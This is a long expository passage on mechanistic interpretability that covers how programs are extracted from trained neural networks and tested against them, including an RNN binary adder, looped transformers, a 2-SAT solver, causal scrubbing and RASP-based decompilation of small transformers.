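MIPS produced the following program from an RNN trained to add binary numbers. I have changed only the layout. The inputs c and d are the current digits of the two numbers, starting with the least significant.

```
a = 0;  b = 0
for each pair of digits c, d:
    next_a = b xor c xor d
    next_b = (b + c + d > 1)
    a = next_a;  b = next_b
    output a
```

"Xor" gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The variable a is the digit to write down, and b is the carry, as in school addition. To add 3 and 1, the program reads their binary digits from right to left, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. At the first step, the digits 1 and 1 give an output of 0, and b becomes 1. At the second step, the digits 1 and 0 plus the carried 1 give 0 again, and b stays 1. At the third step, only the carried 1 is left, so the output is 1. The output digits 0, 0, 1, in the same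 right-to-left order, represent 4.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark, meaning that its Python program gave the right output every time. The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when it had to write code from examples, and it failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. In the journal version's breakdown by formula type, MIPS solved 17 of 18 tasks that needed linear formulas and 10 of 15 that needed Boolean ones, but only 5 of 27 that needed other integer formulas. Its failures included balanced brackets, running minimum and running maximum. In some failed tasks the hidden states were too noisy to give an exact table, and in others the network stored information as a continuous quantity that had no clusters to find.

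Michaud and colleagues took the adder's variables from the network's hidden states, so the program is based on more than the network's outputs. But they do not report changing a hidden state to see whether the network and the program responded the same way. They used Dafny, a language with tools for proving programs correct, to prove that the extracted code correctly adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers, though this proof does not cover the network.

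The missing intervention matters less for an RNN than one might expect. The hidden state is the network's only memory, so replacing the whole state with one from another run has the same effect as changing the earlier inputs. If we run the adder on 3 + 1 and overwrite its state after the first digit with the one from 0 + 0, it continues as though both first digits had been 0 and computes 2 + 0. A network that adds correctly on every input must give the predicted output after any such swap. It must also have different hidden states for "carry" and "no carry", because the same next digits need different answers in the two cases. Output accuracy is therefore better evidence here than it was for the network that returned the larger of two numbers.

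It still doesn't show that the state divides into a and b as it does in the program. We would test that by changing the part that stands for b and leaving a alone. It also doesn't show how f computes the next carry, because "(b and c) or (b and d) or (c and d)" has the same truth table as `b + c + d > 1`, and MIPS chose between such formulas by length.

### Loops inside transformers

A looped transformer passes activations through the same block of layers several times before producing an output. Like an RNN, it reuses its weights, but it keeps a separate residual stream for each token throughout. Researchers can therefore replace one part of its state and leave the rest unchanged, which tests more than changing the input would.

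Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, made such tests on a task with an obvious loop. The input is a starting entity and a list of relations, as in "Ada, mother, employer" for the employer of Ada's mother, though their entities and relations were arbitrary. The program is:

```
e = starting entity
for each relation r, left to right:
    e = r(e)
```

One of their models kept the current entity in the residual stream of a marker at the end of the input. They replaced that stream with the one from another example but kept the original relations. If the stream holds the current entity, the next loop should apply the original example's relation to the other example's entity. The model did this in every case at the fifth relation and in 95.2% of cases at the fourteenth, although it was trained on at most eleven relations. Neither example alone produces this combination,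 so the model can't have been copying a finished answer.

The researchers also found something like an instruction pointer in the model's activations, a counterpart to control flow that they could alter directly. Each relation's stream changes after the model has used it. When they gave the next relation the state it would normally have later, the model skipped it and applied the following one in 58 of 58 cases within the training range and 54 of 58 beyond it. At the fourteenth relation, a similar replacement cut accuracy from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding back the average difference between "unused" and "used" states restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

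The match with the program breaks down on long inputs. With 29 relations, the model carried out only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 correctly. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when Liang and colleagues replaced the marker's state with the one from a shorter version of the same input. The weights were the same in every loop, but the state had deteriorated, which does not happen to a variable in a program.

In a second model, with a different design, an entity could stay readable after it was no longer usable. After further loops, a score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038, but the model's own output layer still decoded one such entity correctly 96.9% of the time, so a probe would have found the variable in both conditions.

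Some models reached the right answer without representing all the intermediate values. One task was to multiply the current number by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. If the next input is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so all later results are the same for either number. A model can merge such values early and still always give the right answer. The step-by-step program would then describe the model's answers but not its internal states, just as describing bubble sort as a way to turn an unsorted list into a sorted one leaves out its steps.

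One loop in the network also doesn't have to match one loop in the program. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained models to take eight steps along a graph in six or eight loops. The same model could move one node per loop on some inputs and two on others. They then froze a model and trained two small linear maps to adjust the state that entered one extra loop. The model moved one node further in 99.6% of cases with the first map, compared with 48.2% without it, and two nodes further in 98.2% of cases with the second.

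This resembles setting a branch variable. The maps adjust each token separately, so they can't look up the next node, and the frozen loop has to do it. However, Wu and colleagues trained the maps to have this effect, so the result shows that the loop can do either step, but only suggests that the model normally selects between them in the same way. Control also weakened with repetition, and by the third extra loop, one-node steps were right 56.3% of the time and two-node steps 23.6%.

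A loop-state swap is informative only to the extent that it rules out alternatives. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Inside the Loop*, where models followed a cycle of sixteen nodes for a given number of steps. When the researchers replaced a run's state with the state from a run that had started elsewhere on the same cycle, the models finished the other run's walk. This worked every time in two of the three models if the swap came after the second loop or later, and in the third after the sixth.

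This result is expected if the model runs a loop whose state holds the current node. But the copied state might instead contain the other run's answer, or a plan for reaching it, and the output would be the same when both runs are on the same cycle. Copying the state from a run on a different cycle distinguishes these explanations. A model running a true loop should continue from the copied node along the receiving run's cycle. Only one of five models did this, so for the other four, the same-cycle swap is weak evidence of a loop.

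Sesodia and colleagues also compared looped models with an ordinary transformer of 32 layers, the same depth as a four-layer block used eight times. In the looped models, probes usually found the successive nodes of the walk in order, about one per loop when there were enough loops and several per loop when there weren't. The ordinary transformer could also learn the task with a lower learning rate. In the example they examined most closely, no node after the start was readable before layer 26, but all of them, including the answer, were readable by layer 30.

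In larger looped language models, one loop may correspond to a whole round of processing rather than a line of code. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each loop repeats the stages that an ordinary model goes through over its whole depth. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that when researchers altered the state in only one loop, later loops recomputed content from the original text and partly restored the original answer. A program for such a model would therefore need a step that rereads the input. Without that step, it would predict that the altered value persists, and the result would count against the program.

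## A transformer that solves 2-SAT, checked step by step

In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) wrote a complete program to describe a small transformer and measured how well each step matched the model. The work on the binary adder also gave a complete program but included no interventions, and the tests on looped transformers covered only one or two variables at a time.

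A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing two literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause. Here is a formula with three clauses:

(x0 or x1) and (not x0 or x1) and (not x1 or x2)

The first two clauses force x1 to be true, whatever x0 is, and the third then forces x2 to be true. Two of the eight possible assignments therefore satisfy the formula. If we add a fourth clause, (not x1 or not x2), no assignment satisfies it.

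That argument followed implications from one clause to the next, and fast 2-SAT algorithms work in roughly the same way. Trying every assignment is slower but always gives the same answer.

### A parser and 34 neurons

Palumbo and colleagues generated random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. Each formula is 41 tokens long, with four tokens per clause (two brackets and two literals) and a final colon, after which the model predicts "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". The transformer has two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second. Its residual stream has 128 numbers per token, and its MLPs have 512 neurons. The model classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

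The first layer appears to parse the formula into clauses. At the second literal of each clause, the layer's attention head puts most of its weight on that literal and the one before, so this position collects the whole clause. The researchers also calculated the lowest weight that a clause's own literals could get in any formula, and it is more than half for every clause but the first. The exception looks harmless because the rest of the weight goes to the opening bracket, which is the same in every formula. The second layer's heads read mostly from these second-literal positions.

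Attention patterns were less help with the second layer, so the researchers turned to its MLP. The direct effect of the layer's attention is always to lower the score for "satisfiable", by less than 6 units, so a positive score has to come from the MLP. Only 34 of its neurons have a real effect on the answer, and all 34 raise that score. Each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Neuron 10, for example, tends to be active when the formula holds with x0 true and the other four variables false. The network therefore seems to try all 32 assignments in parallel:

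```
clauses = the two literals in each pair of brackets
for each of the 34 neurons:
    fires = that neuron's rule, applied to clauses
answer "satisfiable" if any neuron fires
```

Palumbo and colleagues wrote the neurons' rules in two ways. A simple rule lists one or more assignments, and the neuron fires if any of them satisfies the formula. But some assignments lowered a neuron's activation when they satisfied the formula, so they also fitted small decision trees, which allow exceptions. Under its simple rule, neuron 29 fires if the formula is satisfied when only x1 and x2 are true. In its decision tree, the neuron stays off if either of two other assignments also satisfies the formula.

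They also show how one neuron could evaluate an assignment. The neuron starts from a positive value, and attention subtracts a large amount for every clause that the assignment makes false. If every variable in the three-clause formula above is set to false, the clause (x0 or x1) is false and would push the neuron down to 0. This hand construction shows that the architecture can try assignments this way, but the trained weights may do something messier.

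### Four tests for every step

The tests come from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary programs that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It runs a program on simplified values. For example, to find out whether −3 × 5 is negative, we can replace the numbers with their signs and multiply those. An abstraction function α translates real values into simplified ones, and a concretization function γ translates back. In the classic method, γ translates "negative" into the set of all negative numbers, so the analysis covers every possible run. Palumbo and colleagues use a less strict version, in which γ returns one typical set of activations and the program and network only have to agree on most inputs.

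Constructive abstraction also translates network states into program states, but it doesn't require a translation back. With γ, we can run part of the program, turn the result into activations and run the rest of the network on them.

Here zᵢ is the network's activations after step i, pᵢ is the program's i-th step, and sᵢ is the program's state after it runs its first i steps by itself. Restᵢ is the part of the network after step i. The axioms require each equation below to hold at every step, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

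| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The chained program steps reach the network's state | αᵢ(zᵢ) = sᵢ |
| 2. Component equivalence | One program step, starting from the network's state, reaches its next state | αᵢ(zᵢ) = pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁)) |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Replacing all steps up to i keeps the network's answer | Restᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ)) = answer |
| 4. Component replaceability | Replacing only step i keeps the network's answer | Restᵢ(γᵢ(pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁)))) = answer |

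Axioms 2 and 4 check each program step separately by starting it from the network's actual state. Under axioms 1 and 3, the program starts from the input, so its earlier mistakes carry forward. In slides for *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, the later conference version, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues call the overall requirement "invariance to interleaving", meaning that we should be able to switch between program and network without changing the result. They note that Nanda and colleagues' well-known analysis of a modular addition network had evidence resembling axioms 2 and 4 but none for axioms 1 and 3.

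### The measured errors

The table gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the error on each test. "State" refers to axioms 1 and 2, and "answer" to axioms 3 and 4.

| Program step | State, single step | State, chained | Answer, single step | Answer, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Apply simple rules | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
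| Apply tree rules | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Combine, after simple rules | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Combine, after tree rules | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

A single ε must cover every axiom and step, so the whole program's ε is 0.182 with the tree rules and 0.309 with the simple rules.

The clauses matched on all 80,000 test formulas when (x0 or x1) and (x1 or x0) are counted as the same clause. The 0.004% reflects only the sample size. If the order must also match, the error rises to 84.9%, but order doesn't affect the problem and has very little effect on the network's second layer.

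Replacing the first layer with the parser changes up to 4.2% of answers, even though one can read the clauses off the activations perfectly. The second layer also uses information beyond the clauses themselves. The replacement removes any information from earlier clauses held at a clause's position, and it gives the colon the same average activations for every formula.

The tree rules are better at predicting which neurons fire, while the simple rules are better at preserving the answer. The reason can be worked out from the published rules, although the paper doesn't state it. The simple rules list all 32 assignments, so the program that uses them is a correct 2-SAT solver and disagrees with the network only where the network is wrong. Any correct solver, including one that follows implications, would get the same 0.3% for the complete program. The tree rules cover only 30 assignments. If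 a formula's only solution is to make x0 and x2 true and the rest false, no rule fires and the program wrongly answers "unsatisfiable". Comparing only the answers would therefore favor the simple rules, without revealing that they describe the neurons less well.

Even the 0.3% depends on a generous translation, because a neuron counts as firing if its activation is above 0.5, but γ sets every firing neuron to 2. Without this boost, 13.5% of answers change under the simple rules and 24.9% under the tree rules. The network adds up its neurons' effects, whereas the program only checks whether any of them fires. A neuron with an activation of 0.6 and an output weight of 3 raises the score by 1.8, which may not make up for what attention has subtracted unless other neurons also raise the score. The program treats 0.6 and 2 as the same value even though they have different effects later in the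 network, which is the same kind of mistake that produced program A.

### How small errors add up

The 2-SAT program has only three steps, so errors can't build up much. Suppose a network adds 1.1 at each of ten steps, while a program adds 1. We translate the network's state into the program's by dropping everything after the decimal point. The ten inputs are the starting values 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so the program starts at 0 for all of them.

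| Step | Error when checked separately | Error when chained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% |

With a starting value of 0.5, the network is at 4.9 after four steps and 6.0 after five. The separate check fails at the fifth step because it predicts 4 + 1 = 5, but the network is at 6. At the sixth step, the check starts from the network's 6 and correctly predicts 7. The chained program has only reached 6 by then and stays behind.

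The first error in a chain must occur at a step that also fails when checked separately. So if each step fails on a share ε of inputs, a chain of i steps fails on at most i × ε of them, and this example reaches that limit. A later step can also produce the right output despite an earlier mistake. The last step of the 2-SAT program often does, because it outputs "satisfiable" if any one neuron fires, even if the program is wrong about another neuron.

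### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests composition by disturbing all the steps at once. The method makes only changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right, whereas the interchange interventions in earlier sections mostly tested whether changing a variable's value had the predicted effect.

For each variable in the program, the procedure replaces the corresponding activations with those from another input, chosen at random from inputs that give the variable the same value. Components that the hypothesis leaves out get activations from any random input. The procedure works backwards from the output, choosing new inputs at every step. If the hypothesis is correct, the network's performance should not drop.

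Program A for finding the larger of two numbers would fail. Its branch variable has the same value on (5, 2) and (9, 1), because the first number is larger in both. Copying Y1 and Y2 from the second run into the first should therefore leave the output at 5, but it changes the output to (8 + 0 + 7)/2 = 7.5.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the method on a transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. In the proposed explanation, two attention heads test whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third tests whether the depth ever falls below zero. The score is 100% if the loss (the measure of error used in training) stays the same, and 0% if it is as bad as with shuffled labels. Adding details of how the first two heads work gave a score of 88%, and adding only those for the third gave 84%. Adding both gave 72%,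 a shortfall of 28 points, which is the sum of the separate shortfalls of 12 and 16. This last test combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

The researchers tested an explanation of how a small language model does induction, which means continuing a repeated passage by finding the earlier copy. A simple version of the explanation scored 35%, and a more complicated one scored 86%. It is hard to say what counts as a good score, and one of the researchers admitted in a comment a few months later to not knowing what the numbers meant.

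*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested causal scrubbing on small computations whose workings were known. One added four digits in the order ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. There were 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order, and all of them predict the same total. Scrubbing gave an error of about zero only for the true order and the one that exchanges x0 and x1, because the others permit swaps that change the real partial sums. Scrubbing can therefore reject a program that has the right outputs but the wrong intermediate steps.

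Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two computations that give the same outputs if the hypothesis doesn't mention their intermediate steps. For example, a computation that tests whether 1/x0 < 1/x1 passes as one that tests whether x0 > x1, because the two tests agree on all positive numbers and the hypothesis treats the comparison as one step. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because a hypothesis that names either feature permits the same swaps.

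A worse failure occurs when errors cancel. Suppose the task is to compute whether two bits differ, but the network just returns the first bit. It is wrong on half of the four inputs. Under the false hypothesis that it returns the second bit, scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomizes the first. The network's answer is now random, so it is still wrong half the time, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Checking each input separately would reveal the problem. On 00, the average error rises from 0 to 0.5, while on 01 it falls from 1 to 0.5.

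Redwood Research describes a related problem with components that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always works, these components only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that leaves them out can look complete. Redwood proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way lowers its score the most.

### What to check before accepting a program

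1. Which inputs do the tests cover? The 2-SAT program reads fixed positions, so it applies only to formulas with ten clauses. There are more than ten billion billion of these, and a sample of 80,000 can miss rare failures. A solver can sometimes check every input, as a later section explains.
2. Does every step have its own test? If the program's second step were simply "decide whether the clauses are satisfiable", a good match wouldn't distinguish trying assignments from following implications.
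3. Do the steps still match when chained, with no corrections from the network along the way? Both the states and the final answer need checking, because a tolerant last step can hide mistakes in the states.
4. Would a wrong program fail the same tests? Useful controls include a different algorithm with the same outputs and the right operations in the wrong order. Comparing results input by input also helps, because an average can hide errors that cancel.

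## Small transformers translated into RASP programs

Palumbo and colleagues studied the neurons of their 2-SAT network and then wrote the program by hand. Huang and colleagues, who found the four-line program for tracking nested brackets, automated most of this process. Their method rewrites an entire transformer as a very long program in a dialect of RASP and then shortens it.

### A language for transformers

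*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the original RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP variable is a list with one value for each position in the input. An element-wise operation works on each position separately, as an MLP does. `select` compares each position (the query) with every position (the key) and marks the keys that meet a condition. `aggregate` then averages a variable over the marked keys. Together, `select` and `aggregate` correspond to an attention head.

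In slightly simplified notation, this program sorts a list of different numbers:

```
smaller = select(keys = numbers, queries = numbers, key < query)
rank    = how many keys "smaller" marks for each query
pick    = select(keys = rank, queries = places, key = query)
sorted  = aggregate(pick, numbers)
```

On the list 5, 9, 2, the first line marks one number smaller than 5, two smaller than 9 and none smaller than 2, so the ranks are 1, 2 and 0. Places are numbered from 0, so place 0 picks the number with rank 0, which is 2, and places 1 and 2 pick 5 and 9. Each average covers a single number, so `aggregate` copies it.

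Bubble sort needs more passes for longer lists, but this program always takes four steps. RASP has if-then expressions, but like an ordinary transformer, it has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input.

A RASP program can also be used to estimate how many layers and heads a task requires. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the estimated size on eight tasks, and the best network for each was right about 96% of the time or more. However, the attention patterns fully matched the RASP program for only one task. Sorting networks with one layer fewer than estimated still reached 99%, and they spread their attention almost evenly over the input. They had apparently learned to count how often each symbol occurred, which is enough to sort a list when there are few possible symbols. A short RASP program therefore shows that a transformer could perform a task that way, but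 a trained one may do it differently.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. It turns element-wise operations into MLPs and `select`–`aggregate` pairs into attention heads, then arranges these in layers so that each step comes after the steps it depends on.

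The resulting network has a known program and a known alignment map, so researchers can use it to check interpretability methods (a later section has an example). Lindner and colleagues consider passing these checks a minimum requirement, because compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones.

They also made compiled networks less tidy by training a projection that squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A network that computes the share of "x" tokens so far needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The original network used a separate dimension for each place a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number.

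Lindner and colleagues conclude that compressed networks may not stay faithful to their RASP programs. Under causal abstraction, though, a network can store a variable in a new way and remain faithful if a new alignment map can translate it. Showing whether the network still uses the stored number as the program does would require intervening on that number, which measuring cosine similarity doesn't do.

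### From weights to a program

Huang and colleagues instead start with transformers that they trained by standard methods and translate them into D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). In this language, `select` gives each key a score instead of just marking it. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, as in a real attention head.

The scores come from a table A, with a row for each possible query value and a column for each possible key value. The network's weights determine this table. If the matrix E contains the code for each token, and Q and K are the matrices that a head uses to compute its queries and keys, then

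A = Eᵀ Qᵀ K E

is a table with one score for every pair of tokens. The individual dimensions of the residual stream usually mean nothing to a reader, but the rows and columns of A have names. If the high scores are all on the diagonal, for example, the head attends to earlier copies of the current token. Similar tables relate tokens to positions, or positions to one another.

Layer normalization, the rescaling step in each layer, makes this rewriting harder. It divides a token's activations by their standard deviation, which changes from input to input, so a fixed table can't include it. Huang and colleagues prove that the translation into D-RASP is exact if a constant can replace this divisor without affecting the network's outputs. The program then gives the same outputs as the network, and its variables are enough to reconstruct the residual stream at every layer. In practice, they train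 the constants and accept that the program agrees with the network slightly less often.

The exact program is usually far too long to read, because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. A transformer with four heads per layer starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each head in the first layer produces a new average of each, which adds eight variables and brings the total to 10. The method also tries to split each MLP into separate functions of its inputs, which doubles the total to 20. Each further layer multiplies the total by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables. Each head in that layer needs a table for every pair of variables, and four heads times 2,000² pairs is 16 million lines. The complete program for four layers has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for one layer.

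To shorten the program, the method attaches a gate to each connection. A closed gate ablates the connection by replacing the activation with a learned constant. Training rewards closed gates and penalizes changes in the network's predictions. The method first removes connections between whole components, then separates what is left into paths and pairs of variables, so it never has to write out a program with millions of lines.

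The last step replaces the remaining tables and functions with readable ones from a library, where possible. The library's tables include "key = query" and "key = query − 1", and its functions include one that sets the largest entry of a list to 1 and the rest to 0. In the published programs, this worked for 34% of `select` operations, 30% of the tables that produce output scores and 19% of MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from charts of their entries or of sample inputs and outputs, so even a short program can take some effort to read.

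### A program for copying

The network that copies strings without repeated symbols, mentioned earlier, has two layers with one head each, and the method replaced all its operations with readable ones. Leaving out the special rules for markers, the program is:

```
prev   = the token at the preceding position
next   = the token at the position whose "prev" is the current token
output = next, or the end marker if there is nothing to copy
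```

The first two lines are each a `select` and an `aggregate`. The table shows the program copying 7, 3, 9.

| Token | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `prev` | | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 |
| Output | | | | | 7 | 3 | 9 | end |

At the separator, a special rule retrieves the first symbol of the string, 7. The model appends the 7 to its input and runs again. The only earlier position whose `prev` is 7 holds a 3, so the program outputs 3, and the same step then leads from 3 to 9. After the final 9, the only match is the separator, so there is no symbol left to copy and a constant preference for the end marker decides the output. The program has no loop, and copying continues only because the model runs once for each new token.

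The program depends on the string having no repeated numbers. In the string 7, 3, 7, 9, both 3 and 9 come after a 7, so `next` would be an average of the two.

Attention heads that carry out the second line are called induction heads, and language models have them too. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had already listed a RASP program for copying without repeats, and Huang and colleagues recovered the same mechanism from a trained network. This makes the result more convincing than if they had thought of the explanation after seeing the weights.

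For sorting, the method found an algorithm that doesn't compute ranks, unlike the four-line RASP program above. At each step, the network gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the one it has just written, and an MLP then picks the number with the most weight. On 5, 9, 2, it writes the smallest number, 2, then 5, then 9, and stops when there is no larger number.

### Which networks have short programs

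Like the network for nested brackets, all the others were trained on inputs of fewer than 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. Success on inputs longer than those in training is called length generalization. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* and later work conjecture that transformers achieve it on tasks that have short RASP programs. If transformers do so by running such programs, it should be possible to extract the programs from the trained networks.

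The results mostly fit this prediction. On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, some networks generalized, and the method found a program for each. On the other three (copying strings with repeats, checking whether the number of 1s is even, and adding binary numbers), no network generalized and the method failed.

The tests also included 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as having correctly nested brackets. Networks generalized on 14 of them. The method succeeded on nine of those 14 and on none of the three where networks did not generalize.

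The programs were often very short. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer network to find the most frequent letter in a string. Their exact translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, but both came down to the same three:

```
shares     = average of the tokens so far
scores     = shares
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The average gives each letter's share of the string, so the most frequent letter gets the highest score. The four-layer network needed no more steps than the one-layer network.

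A failed translation doesn't prove that a network has no short program. All five failures among the generalizing languages occurred because no constant could replace layer normalization. One failure involved brackets nested at most three deep, though the method worked for limits of two, four and twelve. The program for a limit of four would also work for three with a different threshold. The network may have learned that program in a form the method can't handle, or it may have learned something else.

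The link with length generalization also comes partly from how the test is designed. Huang and colleagues normally require a program to match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including any mistakes the network makes. A network that fails on long inputs may make mistakes that no short program would reproduce. The researchers checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on the longest ones. When the program had to match the network only on short inputs, three of the six could be translated. The other three were still too complex to translate, even on inputs where they gave the right answers.

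### What 90% agreement establishes

Huang and colleagues call a translation "causally faithful" if it gives the same output as the network on at least 90% of test inputs. This standard is strict in that a single different token anywhere in the answer counts as a mismatch, but it compares only behaviour and allows mismatches on up to 10% of inputs.

Two of the published programs fall below 90% agreement when the readable replacements are used. One finds the more common bit in each of three interleaved bit strings, and its agreement drops from 92% to 80%. The other counts from one number to another, and its agreement drops from 94% to 86%. For both tasks, programs from networks with a different architecture stay above 90%.

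Agreement on outputs is stronger evidence here than it was for the two programs that return the larger of two numbers. The exact translation includes an alignment map, since every variable corresponds to a known part of the network's computation. Pruning is also a causal test, which shows that the network can produce nearly the same outputs without the removed parts.

But the final program is no longer an exact translation of the network. Constants replace the divisors in layer normalization, new functions replace some MLPs, and simple tables replace some learned ones. Huang and colleagues check how these changes affect the output, but not whether each remaining variable still has the value the network computes. The output can be accurate even when the variables are not, as in the 2-SAT program, where large errors in the neurons' states had little effect on the answer.

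Pruning can also hide a second mechanism. If a network finds the next symbol in two ways, either of which is enough, the method can remove one without changing the outputs, and the short program will then describe only the other.

Interchange interventions on the original network could reveal either problem. For the copying network, we could use 7, 3, 9 as the base and 5, 7, 2 as the source. At the second and third symbols, `prev` is 7 and 3 in the base, and 5 and 7 in the source. If we copy the source's values into the base, `prev` becomes 7 at the position that holds 9, so the program should follow 7 with 9 instead of 3. Neither string contains 7 followed by 9, so the network could produce this only by combining the base's symbols with the source's record of preceding symbols. If it still wrote 3, it would have to be using another method, perhaps keeping track of positions.

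### One task, several programs

Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point. The table shows how many networks generalized and how many the method could translate. For the translated networks, it also shows how many different circuits were left after pruning and how many different programs there were.

| Task | Generalized | Translated | Circuits | Programs |
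|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| More common bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

For the most frequent letter, seven different circuits translated to the same program, because a program doesn't specify which head or layer carries out a step. Comparing the circuits would have exaggerated the differences between these networks. The last two tasks, however, had four programs each. Networks that generalize also don't always have short programs, or the reverse. Two networks for interleaved strings had programs even though they did poorly on long inputs, and three that copied strings without repeated pairs generalized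 but weren't successfully translated.

Even a single network can switch programs during training. When symbols may repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols may not, a network copying a sequence has to match two symbols to find its place. After 3,300 training steps, one network scored the two matches separately and added the scores. By the end of training, it used an MLP to combine three neighbouring symbols into a single value and matched those values. Its accuracy on the longest inputs was almost the same at both points (99.8% and 99.7%), so tests of its behaviour would not have revealed the change.

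These are differences between networks, or between stages of training. Several programs can also fit the same network at a single stage, as a later section explains. Repeated pruning still gave fairly stable results. For 10 of 21 networks, every run that kept agreement above 90% led to the same program.

### Networks built to be readable

Researchers can train a transformer that is easy to convert into code instead of translating an ordinary one. In Transformer Programs (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted a transformer to discrete choices, so each trained network corresponds directly to a program. Zhang, Bi and colleagues build on that design in *Weights to Code* (2026), but note that such programs typically work with categories or a limited grid of values. Their Discrete Transformer also handles continuous numbers.

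In a Discrete Transformer, every number in the residual stream is a separate variable. Layers append new variables and never change the old ones. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP computes one number, usually from two others. At the start of training, a head can blend several positions, but gradually changing one setting restricts it to one position.

Zhang and colleagues then work out what each head copies, such as the previous value or the largest value in a recent window. They use symbolic regression to find a formula for each MLP, as the MIPS method does for recurrent networks, and combine the results into Python code.

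One task was to decide whether the current bit x differs from the previous bit p. With rounded numbers, the extracted code amounts to:

```
v      = 3.57 × (p − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61
output = 0.17x + 0.17p − 0.56v
```

Algebra reduces this to x + p − 2xp, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same. The short formula is much easier to read, but it omits `v`, the one intermediate value that the MLP computes. We could change `v` in both the network and the longer code and compare the results, but we can't do this with the short formula.

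The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also had low error on five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle. They were 99% accurate on binary addition, for which MIPS found an exact program. The worst results were 67% on a task about division by 3 and 2% on a simulation of magnetic motion, neither of which MIPS solved.

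Zhang and colleagues say they deliberately gave up some expressive power for interpretability. A small model with two-input MLPs failed to compute whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s. Its typical error was 0.47, close to the 0.5 it would get by always answering one half. Three-input MLPs solved the task.

Restricting attention also has a drawback. A head that copies from one position at a time can't average over a whole string, so tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as inputs get longer. An ordinary head can average in one step, which is all the three-line program for the most frequent letter needs. Zhang and colleagues had to restore ordinary soft attention for a task that required a running average.

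The restrictions also affect which algorithm a network learns. To find the larger of two neighbouring numbers, a Discrete Transformer normally used an MLP to compute p + ReLU(x − p). When the researchers removed the MLPs, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head instead. A program from a restricted network is therefore weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer does the same task.

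### Why language models are harder

Each of these networks learned one small task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short RASP program, because its training text covers so much, including grammar and facts about the world. Weiss and colleagues had also not expected anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language.

A language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Huang and colleagues point to induction heads as a sign of this, but Redwood Research's tests suggest that even for induction, a simple program may leave out a good deal.

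## Programs put in place of attention heads in language models

Researchers may not be able to write a program for a whole language model, but they can write one for a single component, run it in that component's place and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Palumbo and colleagues tested the separate steps of their 2-SAT program in much the same way.

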